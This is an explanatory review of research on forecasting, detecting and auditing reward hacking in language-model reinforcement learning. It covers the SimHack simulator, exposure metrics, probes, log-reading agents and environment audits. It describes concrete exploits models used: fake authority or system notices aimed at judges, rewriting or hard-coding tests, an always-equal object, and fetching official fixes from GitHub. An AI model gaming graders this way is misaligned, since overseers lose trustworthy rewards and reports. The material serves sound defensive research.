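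Exploit strings had made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which is far more than a developer would be likely to include by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more policies with only two exploits each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which the policy tried one exploit more often but the judge accepted the other more often. Each pair had two runs, one of which appears here:

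| Judge | Exploit | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewards per step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | First, at step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty claim of proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Did not take hold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | First, at step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | Took hold at step 50 |
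| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty claim of proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | First, at step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Did not take hold |

The exploit with the higher exposure appeared first in all six runs. Predictions based on the false-positive rate would have been wrong for the first two pairs, and a prediction based on propensity would have been wrong for the last pair.

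Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose clear cases. They trained a policy only if the leading exploit had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the runner-up, and they dropped another pair because small measurement errors could have changed which exploit each factor favoured. The six successes are good evidence that both factors matter, but they don't show how often exposure would predict the right exploit when two have nearly equal exposure, as they did in the failed prediction.

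### Why higher exposure means earlier onset

Suppose an exploit takes hold once it has earned a fixed number of rewards, say 300. An exploit that earns three per step will take hold in 100 steps, and one that earns six per step will take hold in 50. The time to onset is then inversely proportional to exposure, the number of rewards earned per step, so the exploit with the highest exposure takes hold first.

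The 12 runs fit this relationship closely. With exposure measured in rewards per step, Lyu and colleagues' fit is approximately:

onset step = 281 ÷ exposure^1.03

An exposure of 3.1 gives an onset around step 88, and doubling the exposure moves it to around step 43. However, the number of rewards an exploit earns before it takes hold varies, and ranged from 234 to 804 for the winning exploits. They also earned rewards faster than their initial exposure implied, because each reward made the exploit more common. The forecasts therefore need wide margins, such as a 90% window from step 44 to step 153 for an exposure of 3.33. In the six runs with two exploits, every winner took hold inside its window but earlier than forecast, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

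### When another exploit takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it shouldn't be expected to predict what happens after training changes that policy. In three of the four runs where the first exploit to take hold had the lower false-positive rate, the other exploit took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. The later exploit's exposure before training was at most 1.46 in these three runs.

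The run with "{" and "Thought process:" shows why. At first, the judge accepts about 22% of the policy's responses. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the average push that training gives an exploit is its propensity multiplied by the gap between its own acceptance rate and that 22%:

push on "{" = 0.025 × (0.69 − 0.22) ≈ 0.012

push on "Thought process:" = 0.007 × (0.86 − 0.22) ≈ 0.004

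The bracket spreads faster because the policy writes it more often. Once nearly every response in a group is a bracket, the judge accepts about 69% of the group, and another bracket has no advantage. "Thought process:" still has an advantage of 17 percentage points, so it keeps growing. In all six runs where a later exploit took hold, it had a higher false-positive rate than the earlier one.

One loophole can replace another only if the policy is still using it when it would earn more reward. In one run, the judge accepted empty claims of proof more often than the claims of authority that the policy had settled on, but the policy had stopped claiming proof, so it kept claiming authority.

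Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting point shapes what it learns from reinforcement learning, found similar behaviour in a simple mathematical model. In one version, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and a hack always succeeds. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to work honestly, then switches to the hack if training continues. When each update uses only a few samples, two runs from the same starting point can end with different behaviour because one happened to sample the hack early.

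Exposure better predicts what will go wrong in a short training run. If the run is long, a developer should also look at the exploits with the highest false-positive rates, even those that seem too rare at the start to matter.

### The same flaws with different policies

Other experiments support the idea that propensity helps determine whether a model exploits a flaw, though none measured exposure. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer, but only two learned to cheat.

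Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2% of which were hacks. During subsequent reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on 80% to 90% of problems at their peak, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. In another experiment, with three smaller models, they kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share of hacks. Hacking began later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

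The examples may also have influenced which loophole the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the tests, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target number to match a sum it could do. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Su (2026) describes a case without planted exploits in *When the Judge Gets Played*. Su trained four models with four reward mixes, and 12 of the 16 runs used GPT-4o to judge answers to factual questions. In one of those 12, Qwen3-4B began to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. At the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of the model's answers on a held-out set as correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer.

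The judge's bias extended beyond that run. When Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to the answers of other Qwen3-4B versions without changing their content, the judge's scores rose by about 7 to 13 points. Most of the policies never exploited this bias. This may be because the models differed in how often they used such formatting before training, which Su didn't measure, or it may be due to chance.

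In each of eight runs, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a bonus of the same size for one planted feature, such as certain words or a phrase of self-praise. Six runs ended in hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478. The bonus for certain words led to hacking at step 116 when the model trained on general instructions and at step 460 when it trained on health questions. Phrases of blessing never took over in the instruction-following task, and a required layout never did in the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that these two features were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

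In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, an exploit always replaced the answer, so its reward depended only on the judge's mistake. Self-praise or a special word can accompany a good answer and benefit from its reward. Egashira and colleagues found that even a rare pattern could spread if it tended to appear in correct responses. A forecast for exploits of this kind needs to include the quality of the responses containing them, which exposure leaves out, as well as how often the exploits occur and how often the grader wrongly rewards them.

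### Exploits too rare to measure

The largest gap in the evidence is that Lyu and colleagues never tested exposure on a naturally occurring exploit, because none of the three control runs ended in exploitation. All three matching runs with planted exploits did, and this contrast supports the claim that propensity is a cause of hacking. The effect of dose was less certain and fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Exploits took hold in none of 112 cases at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest.

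Even if a judge had accepted every exploit the original policy produced, the policy's starting exposure would have been below 0.03 rewards per step. At 0.03, the onset formula gives more than 10,000 steps. This is not a forecast, because the formula is based on exposures at least about 70 times higher. A rare exploit might disappear long before then, or a stronger policy might find a new one. But a 300-step control run can't show that natural exploits would stay harmless in a much longer run.

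EleutherAI tried to estimate such rare propensities without drawing millions of samples, using a technique called importance sampling. It fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to produce exploits, took the opening words of the copy's reasoning, and had the model under study continue from them. If the model would write a given opening once in a million attempts, and that opening leads to an exploit half the time, it accounts for one exploit in every two million attempts. Adding up the contributions of many openings should give the total rate.

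Early in training, the estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. Of 56 exploits at one early checkpoint, 62.5% had no words about cheating in their reasoning, so openings about cheating did not capture the most common way exploits arose. The upward trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would later become common. However, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, and most of the comparison was with models that had never seen exploits. The trend comes from the first few checkpoints of a run, so developers could use it as a warning early in training but not before training starts.

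Even if an exploit never appears in a sample, a developer can put an upper limit on its exposure. For an exploit absent from 4,000 responses, Lyu and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.19 rewards per step, with 95% confidence. Such limits apply only to exploits that someone knows how to recognize. The study's detectors covered 14 published kinds, and a larger policy, or one working with code and tools instead of whole-number answers, could find others.

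### A risk shared by grader and policy

An environment's hacking risk depends on the model trained in it. Different policies produce different exploits, so the same judge can be safe for one policy and easily exploited by another. Even so, Lyu and colleagues' forecasts relied heavily on the judge's error rates. Finding that a grader rejects every known exploit provides useful information about any policy that will train against it. But if the grader accepts several, predicting which will matter first requires samples from the policy.

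The two measurements can be made separately, which saves work when a developer changes only the judge or only the policy. When Lyu and colleagues added a newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they measured its false-positive rates and combined them with the propensities they had already recorded. The judge accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else. In one version of the policy, "{" had made up only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, so they predicted that this version would not exploit the judge, and it didn't.

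## Predicting when hacking will take over

Exposure predicts which exploit comes first and roughly when hacking will begin. But Lyu and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of rollouts per prompt in all their main runs. Developers often change such settings, as well as the order of the tasks, and would like to know before paying for a run how each change would affect when hacking begins.

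### Simulating a training run

SimHack, a simulator that Deng and colleagues built at Google Research, forecasts the onset of hacking without training the model. It replaces the model's billions of parameters with three probabilities for each prompt: that a rollout will be correct, a hack, or something else.

Most of the experiments use the LeetCode loophole, in which a model can define the function that tests its own program. A program earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the model's own. To find the starting probabilities, Deng and colleagues sampled the starting policy 1,024 times on each of 992 problems and sorted the responses into the three groups.

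The simulation then steps through the run. The recipe determines which problems come next, normally 16 at a time. For each problem, the simulation draws 16 imaginary rollouts at random, so a problem with a 2% probability of hacking will usually produce no hacks. It gives each rollout an advantage, calculated much as in GRPO, and uses the advantages to update the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch.

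The updates work through an offset for each problem and behaviour, which starts at zero:

weight of a behaviour = starting probability × e^offset

new offset = old offset + step size × (A × old offset + b)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the three gives the new probabilities. The offset for "something else" stays at zero. A strengthens or weakens tendencies that training has already produced, and b adds a push from the successes in the current batch, including successes on other problems. (The full version also smooths the updates over successive steps.)

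Suppose that at the start of training, 1% of attempts at a problem are hacks, 19% are correct and 80% fail in other ways. If the offset reaches 2 for hacking and 0.5 for correct work, hacking rises to 6%. If the offset for hacking then grows to 5, hacking rises to 57%. Hacking can therefore stay rare for a long time while its offset grows steadily, and then take over quickly.

Deng and colleagues estimated A and b from real training runs. Each problem has one set of numbers for how strongly its successes affect other problems and another for how strongly it responds to theirs. They adjusted these numbers to make the behaviour recorded at each step of those runs as probable as possible. To forecast a new recipe, they ran the simulation 100 times, which gave a range of predictions for the step at which half the rollouts are hacks.

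### Small reference runs and large targets

Deng and colleagues collected 325 real runs covering 33 combinations of model, environment and settings, using about 9,000 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, all with the same random order of problems. They then forecast the results of eight recipes for the larger Qwen3-4B and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each recipe.

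They also tried forecasting from real runs of the target recipe. They repeatedly split the ten runs in half, used one half to predict the other, and averaged the results.

| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual onset across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Average loss when predicting an early onset | 7.9% | 8.3% |

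The simulation could beat real runs because onset varies so much between repeated runs that the median of five is a noisy estimate. More real runs would probably narrow the gap. The last row scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset, with a larger penalty for being too late than too early. A developer choosing a safe point to stop training would care most about this measure, but SimHack was hardly better on it.

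One of the eight recipes, which uses a lower learning rate, also makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both had an error of zero on it, probably because hacking seldom or never became dominant and Deng and colleagues count such runs as reaching onset at the final step. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. SimHack was still more accurate on six of the other seven recipes.

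The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 hours each. Running each of the eight recipes five times on the larger model would take nearly 2,000 hours. These figures exclude sampling from the starting policy. Sampling 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems produces about a million responses, roughly 17 times as many as an average training run in the collection. Generating responses takes less compute than training on them, and the same sample can be used for every recipe with the same starting policy, but generating a million responses still takes much more compute than generating a few thousand.

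### Why the starting rate did not fix the date

All eight recipes in the main test began with the same Qwen3-4B policy, so their starting hack rates were identical. A forecaster who used only that rate would have predicted the same onset for all of them.

In the hidden-word runs at Prime Intellect, more common exploits generally spread sooner, but those runs changed the word and kept the same training recipe. When the recipe or the policy changes, runs with the same average hacking rate can differ in important ways. Suppose two policies each hack in 1% of rollouts, one mostly on hard problems and the other mostly on easy ones. The first policy's hacks get far more reinforcement because fewer correct programs earn reward alongside them.

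Some exploits also transfer better than others. In Deng and colleagues' second environment, the prompt contains a few example tests and an instruction to write the shortest code that passes them. At first, most programs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong attempts, and far fewer clearly hard-coded the expected outputs. But hard-coding came to dominate, probably because it works on any problem with visible examples, while a particular wrong algorithm works on few.

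Hacking doesn't always grow steadily from its starting rate. In Wu and Tang's LeetCode runs, it fell before rising again, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that it eventually reached 99.9% in Phi-4-mini, which then solved only 1.2% of problems. A forecast based on the first few steps could have put the takeover too early, and one based on the later period of low hacking could have failed to predict it at all.

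### Task order and the number of rollouts

SimHack can test a new order of problems with almost no extra computation, so Deng and colleagues used it to look for orders that would delay hacking. They designed candidates by hand, used the simulations to choose four, and trained the model with them. On average, hacking took nearly twice as many training steps (96.6% more) to become dominant as it did under four standard orders. Before hacking took over, the model also solved problems honestly slightly more often, a relative gain of 4.7%.

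The standard orders were a random one, one with easy problems first, one with the problems most prone to hacking first, and one with those problems last. Hacking came early in the easy-first order, so including it in the average makes the delay look larger than it would in a comparison with only the orders where hacking came later. All the orders used the same problems with the same loophole. The result shows that developers can delay hacking by changing the order of the problems, but someone would still have to stop the run before hacking took over.

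An easy-first order only postpones the hard problems, while an easier problem set leaves many of them out. This difference may explain why the easy-first result seems to conflict with *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which found slower hacking on easier problems.

Sampling more rollouts per prompt also tended to make hacking start earlier, but part of the effect comes from measuring onset in steps. A step with 64 rollouts per prompt contains four times as much data as a step with 16, so a run with 64 could reach onset in half as many steps as a run with 16 and still have generated twice as many rollouts by then.

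SimHack can also estimate which problems contribute most to the spread of hacking to other problems. One high-ranking problem was to count the ways to colour a grid, and the model's program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. Training again without the highest-ranked problems would test whether they contribute as much as SimHack estimates.

### The need for runs that have already hacked

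SimHack can forecast a new recipe only after other runs have hacked in the same environment. The numbers that describe how problems affect one another are specific to those problems, so a new problem has none. The small model must also find the loophole. If only the larger model can find it, the reference runs contain no hacks from which to estimate how hacking spreads.

A developer with ten runs full of hacks would often do better to fix the environment. SimHack is more useful when developers can recognize a hack but cannot easily close the loophole, or when they want to know how long they can train before the hack dominates.

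The reference and target models also came from the same family, Qwen3. EleutherAI's work, including its earlier experiments, gives some reason to doubt that predicted dates would transfer between families. In the earlier experiments, EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on coding problems with exploitable graders. It tried single and repeated attempts, different mixes of exploits and different settings. In one typical run, the gap between the flawed grader's reward and a secure grader's reward grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed grader had missed.

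After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS used new exploits more readily than the other model family, which suggests that it would also learn to hack sooner in reinforcement learning, but EleutherAI had not yet tested that. A direct comparison would match how often the two families hack at the start, then train both in the same environment.

### Estimating exploits before they become common

During training, a rise in the probability of an exploit could be a warning sign while actual exploits are still rare. EleutherAI's importance-sampling estimates were far too low early in the run, but their trend may still be useful.

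To test this, EleutherAI tried to predict whether the rate of each kind of exploit would exceed 10% by the end of a fine-tuning run. Six of the 16 cases did. The slope of the estimates up to about step 14 separated these six from the other ten perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC fell to 0.82 when the opening words came from an unrelated fine-tuned model, and to 0.52, close to guessing, when Claude wrote them.

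EleutherAI itself regards the task as too easy, because eight of the ten cases that stayed below the threshold came from models trained on other data. The overall estimates were also erratic. Between steps 6 and 15, the estimated exploit rate fell from 5 in 100,000 to 5 in 100 million, while the real rate rose from 0.3% to 0.45%. The estimate later reached 1.4, which is impossible for a probability.

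Counting exploits might have worked nearly as well for the common kinds, since their overall rate had already risen fifteenfold by step 15. The method could help more with rare kinds. Four kinds never appeared in direct samples before step 25, but the estimates for them were already above zero. These estimates were very noisy, though, and a developer would need to see them predict hacking in a real reinforcement-learning run before relying on them.

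### Asking the model about known hacks

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* looks for a different early sign, which is whether the model understands how an incorrect program could fool the tests. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems with an incomplete test suite that had three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counted as equal to any expected answer.

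At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same programs and asked whether each one solves the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether some mechanism could let it pass despite failing the task. Two language models scored each reply from 0 to 5. The probe score was the share of known hacks for which all three replies scored at least 4.

The score passed 0.35 around step 124, and hacking reached a sustained rate of at least 25% around step 164. The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these runs, so the lead of about 40 steps is not a forecast.

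The better evidence comes from comparing checkpoints with similar hack rates:

| Current hack rate | Hack rate 20 steps later: low probe score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Intermediate | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Twenty steps later, a model that had seldom hacked but had a high score was therefore likely to hack more than one that had already hacked at least 15% of the time but had a low score. The score helped predict later hacking even when the current hack rate was known. The table's 200 checkpoints provide less evidence than 200 separate runs would, because neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are much alike.

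There may also have been a simpler warning. At step 40 in the paper's example, the model was already returning the object that equals everything, apparently believing that this solved the task. By step 140, it acknowledged that the program was wrong but expected it to pass the tests. A developer who knew about this exploit could have searched the rollouts for it long before the probe score passed 0.35.

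A high probe score also doesn't mean hacking is inevitable. When the researchers switched a hacking model to an accurate grader, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, while its probe score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the flawed grader, and the hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The score seems to measure how quickly the model could exploit a loophole, so a developer forecasting hacking also needs to know whether the grader still has a loophole.

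The questions may become less useful for stronger models, which might explain a known hack correctly before any training. Of the models compared, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest final score, 0.82, but it hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. A fixed threshold could therefore give false alarms for one model and late warnings for another.

Activity inside the model associated with reasoning about exploits crossed its threshold around step 96, slightly before the model's replies crossed theirs around step 103. But the researchers identified that pattern of activity using the checkpoint from step 200, when hacking was already common. A live warning system would need a pattern from an earlier run and evidence that it still worked in the new one.

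### Rewarded habits that accompany good work

Wang and colleagues used the judge biases they had planted in an environment called CHERRL to measure how soon a policy found each bias and how quickly it then exploited it. One judge scored the quality of an answer and another awarded the bonus, so comparing the two scores showed when the bonus began to drive training.

They expected the policy to find a bias sooner if the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers, and measured this with an odds ratio:

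odds ratio = odds of the feature in good answers ÷ odds of the feature in poor answers

If 20% of good answers contain self-praise, the odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. If a third of poor answers contain it, the odds are 0.5, and the ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps of training.

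| Training questions | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| General instructions | Required layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| General instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

(On the health questions, step 460 is the onset for self-praise, and the bonus for certain words led to hacking at step 91.)

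Soubki and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the pattern. They show that the change in how common a trait is after an update equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each answer's probability. Suppose half a model's answers are good, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the poor answers by 0.8. If 30% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contain a certain phrase, the share of answers containing it rises from 20% to 22%, even if the grader gives no credit for the phrase. If those two percentages were reversed, the share would fall from 20% to 18%, and a bonus for the phrase would have to offset that drop before the phrase could become more common.

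The ratio predicts onset less reliably than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with smaller and larger bonuses. With the largest bonus, the layout had a higher ratio than the words in health answers (0.95 versus 0.87), but its onset came much later, at step 262 instead of step 70. The ratio also gave the wrong order with the smallest bonus. It may work better for comparing features within one set of questions than across sets, though each set has only three cases.

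The ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. A phrase that appears in one answer in a million can have a ratio above 1, but the policy may never write it during a run. A forecaster would also need the feature's frequency.

How quickly hacking spreads after onset seems to depend on how easily the model can produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B followed the layout only 66% of the time, but it produced each of the other three features at least 95% of the time. Once hacking began, the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. With the standard bonus, the words in health answers went from 20% to 40% in ten steps. A developer can test how much time they might have to respond by asking the starting policy to perform a suspected exploit, which takes little compute.

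### Finding onset in the training log

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches a training log for the start of hacking. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bias or the separate quality score. It compares early and late answers to look for a suspicious change, then narrows down when the change began.

The best version cost about five cents per run and found hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run in which hacking spread gradually. A simpler monitor, which read answers and reasoning from 16 evenly spaced steps, failed to find hacking in three of the six runs.

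The agent had the complete log, which in some runs included hundreds of steps after hacking began. When it could make only a limited number of searches, it often placed the onset near the end, where the hacking was most obvious. These tests show that the agent can reconstruct what happened, but not how soon it would detect hacking during a live run. Running it every ten steps on the growing log would measure that delay.

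A fall in true performance can also reveal hacking, but it gives little warning. When Khalifa and colleagues trained models that could edit their own tests, cheating began as the true reward levelled off in two models and fell in two others. Measuring true performance also requires an accurate grader, and a developer who has one could use it for training instead.

### What each method needs and when it warns

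The methods below are listed from the earliest warning to the latest. No study has compared them on the same runs, so the order does not reflect their accuracy.

| Method | What it needs | Earliest warning | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the grader with known exploits | The environment only | Before training | Which exploits could earn reward, but not when |
| Exposure | The environment and starting policy | Before training | The first exploit and a wide window for its onset |
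| SimHack | The starting policy and earlier runs that hacked in the same environment | Before the target run, but after the reference runs | A range of onset dates for a new recipe |
| Trend in estimated exploit probability | Early checkpoints and a copy of the model trained on exploits | After about 14 steps in a fine-tuning test | Which kinds of exploit will become common |
| Odds ratio | The first 60 steps and a reliable measure of quality | 8 to 418 steps before onset | Which rewarded features will spread sooner |
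| Questions about known hacks | Checkpoints from the run and a collection of hacks | About 40 steps before sustained hacking | Whether hacking will soon increase |
| True reward | The run and an accurate grader | Around onset | Nothing in advance |
| Agent that reads the log | The log, including steps after onset | After onset, as tested | When hacking began |

A developer could start at the top and stop when the answer is clear enough to act on. If the grader rejects every known exploit, the developer may have little reason to build a simulator for them. If it accepts an exploit that the starting policy often produces, closing the loophole is probably more useful than estimating the onset of hacking to within 11%.

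Unknown exploits are harder to forecast. Exposure and SimHack both rely on detectors that recognize a hack, and the questions about known hacks require examples. EleutherAI's method can estimate only the kinds of exploit its graders can detect. The log-reading agent needs the least knowledge of the loophole but gives the latest warning. It starts without a named exploit, and in Wang and colleagues' tests it found habits that nobody had described to it.

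## How environments are audited in practice

Someone has to find a loophole before a developer can forecast when a model will exploit it. A developer may have hundreds of training environments to check, and each fix has to block the exploit without rejecting legitimate solutions. Checking has to continue during training because the model may find flaws the developer missed.

### Anthropic's review system and the April freeze

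Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training, and it has been building tools to monitor reward hacking since that model. It started with a few classifiers, which are programs that each flag a particular kind of behaviour. These grew into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. A person decided whether each environment the review flagged had been flagged correctly.

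By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and flawed ones were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs. It tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software so that every reward and environment had to follow an agreed specification. Meanwhile, the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. The flagged environments, more than 10% of the production mix, could return only after being fixed and passing a new review.

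Anthropic acknowledges that some flawed environments went undetected. It also acknowledges that the monitor flagged some real flaws that human reviewers then dismissed as false alarms, which left those environments in training longer than they should have been. Human review can therefore worsen an automated system as well as improve it, and Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

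Anthropic is reporting on its own work and doesn't give the share of flawed environments its review missed, so the ones it flagged could be nearly all of them or only a small part. A developer could estimate this miss rate by planting known flaws. Suppose the review catches 35 of 50 planted flaws, or 70%, and also finds 100 real ones. The real total would be about 143 (100 ÷ 0.7), with about 43 undetected. If real flaws are harder to spot than planted ones, more would remain.

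### Auditing the rollouts

The company General Reasoning gives more detail about a smaller collection. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments, where up to nine copies of the model work together on a task. The company audited the environments before training and every one to three days during it. Each audit covered between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts.

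The auditors recorded the tool outputs, rewards and errors from each attempt and looked for results that should never occur, such as two final scores for one attempt. They also counted crashes, searched for known signs of cheating, such as reading the grader's files, and looked for large groups of attempts with exactly the same score. They reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what each one did.

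Identical scores can reveal an exploit that nobody has thought to look for. In one environment, the model had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format, and 53 of 225 attempts scored exactly 28.74. A program could earn that score by printing "error" for every input, because many of the tests expected an error. The best honest attempt scored only about a third higher.

By the end of the run, Zarov and colleagues had made 305 fixes in the code of 114 environments. The main kinds of flaw were:

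| Flaw | Environments with at least one fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback, error messages or attached data reveal the answer or hidden tests | 60 |
| Tasks are broken or graded wrongly | 34 |
| One constant answer, or a copy of the input, earns much of the score | 16 |
| A program that should be written from scratch hands the work to an existing tool | 15 |
| The solution is recoverable from files, project history or the web, or the model can alter what the grader reads | 14 |
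| The reward pays for the wrong thing, such as the number of tool calls | 11 |
| The program looks up stored answers | 2 |

An environment can appear in several rows. These figures cover a whole training set, so they are closer to the count a forecaster needs than a collection of famous cases would be. But they are counts of repairs, and Zarov and colleagues do not report how often the model exploited each flaw before they fixed it.

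One team audited its training environments in advance but first found many of the flaws by reading rollouts. When the team closed one route to an unearned reward, the model often switched to another. After the team removed later versions of the code from the project histories in a collection called OpenSWE, the model instead fetched the project or its official fix from GitHub in 24 of the 66 attempts in one audit. Its average score was 0.58 in those attempts and 0.05 in the rest.

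Another repair failed because it only renamed variables in the test programs. The model had to write a C compiler, and the renaming was meant to catch submissions that stored the answers. One submission ignored the names when looking up its answers, so it matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247. The best legitimate score was 289. Changing the structure of the programs, for example by adding redundant parentheses, made the lookup fail 98.6% of the time. Zarov and colleagues consider the only complete fix to be new test programs for every submission.

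*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for training coding agents. The developers prepare the environments, check commands as the agent runs them, and audit finished attempts. Blocked commands return an explanation so the agent can continue honestly. The developers also exclude confirmed hacks from training, though in the LeetCode experiment, attempts to replace the tests became more common despite a similar filter.

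### Asking the model to label its exploits

Reading rollouts is easier if the model points out its own exploits. A developer can arrange this in a trial run before the real one:

1. Add an instruction to the prompt to look for unintended exploits, use any that turn up, and write "CHEAT:" followed by an explanation each time.
2. Train the model with this prompt, so that the reward encourages it to find more exploits.
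3. Search the responses for the label and check whether each reported exploit works.
4. Fix the environment and continue until no new exploits appear.
5. Start the real run with the ordinary prompt.

The developer can also give the model a bonus for finding real exploits and a small penalty for false alarms. Prompting alone may find many exploits, but training reinforces further searching. The method has worked in one environment but has been tested very little.

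A trial run should work best for finding exploits that a model has to reason about, such as editing a test. A habit that raises the reward without such reasoning may never be labelled as an exploit. Under ChatGPT's Nerdy reward, for example, a model could have learned to mention goblins without reasoning that they would raise its score. A trial run could therefore miss the habit even though the grader rewarded it.

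Another proposal would give the model a tool for reporting broken tasks during the real run. An accepted report would earn slightly more reward than a pass, say 1.1 instead of 1. In its report, the model would explain the exploit and submit two nearly identical wrong answers, of which only the one using the exploit passes. Several language-model judges would check the report before a human confirmed it. If the judges rejected it, the model would have to attempt the task without the option of reporting it.

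This proposal was untested when it appeared, and its judges would be another grader that the model could exploit. Suppose the model can solve a task honestly 20% of the time, for an average reward of 0.2. An accepted report would earn 1.1, so false reports would earn more on average than honest attempts if the judges accepted more than about 18% of them. The proposal would counter this by penalizing frequent false reports and including some tasks that the developer is confident are secure. Training the model to report exploits might also make it better at finding them, which would be a problem if it later stopped reporting them.

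### A hacker and a fixer take turns

Developers can also use models that are not in training to search for exploits. In Zhong and colleagues' method, a "hacker" model gets up to three attempts to pass a task without doing it. If it succeeds, a "fixer" model edits the grader to reject the exploit. A "solver" model then attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the program undoes the edit and gives the fixer a record of the failure. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the task has had ten rounds.

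The hacker can read the grader's code, although the agents that later attempt the task usually can't. Seeing the code lets a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might discover without it. The fixers share their repairs, so a fix for one task can protect others that use the same grading code.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. They used Gemini 3 Flash for all three roles, then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the repaired graders. Its attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of its honest attempts that the graders accepted also fell, from 76% to 65%.

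On KernelBench, where a single reference solution replaced the solver, the attack rate fell to zero, but the grader also rejected all honest work. A developer who measured only the attack rate would have missed this problem. After the researchers had the fixer relax two of its defences, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and still rejected every attack.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* adds two safeguards. The first moves the grader into a separate sandbox with only the files it needs to check. The second requires every repair to pass a review, accept known good solutions, and let a new solver succeed. One faulty repair accepted all 11 saved solutions to its task and failed only when a new solver needed a file that the repair had left out.

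The table below shows how Claude Opus 5 did on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks after a weaker model had repaired them:

| Version of the tasks | Attacks that succeed, grader's code hidden | Attacks that succeed, grader's code visible | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate sandbox only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate sandbox and up to 15 rounds of repair | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
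| The same, without checks on the repairs | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

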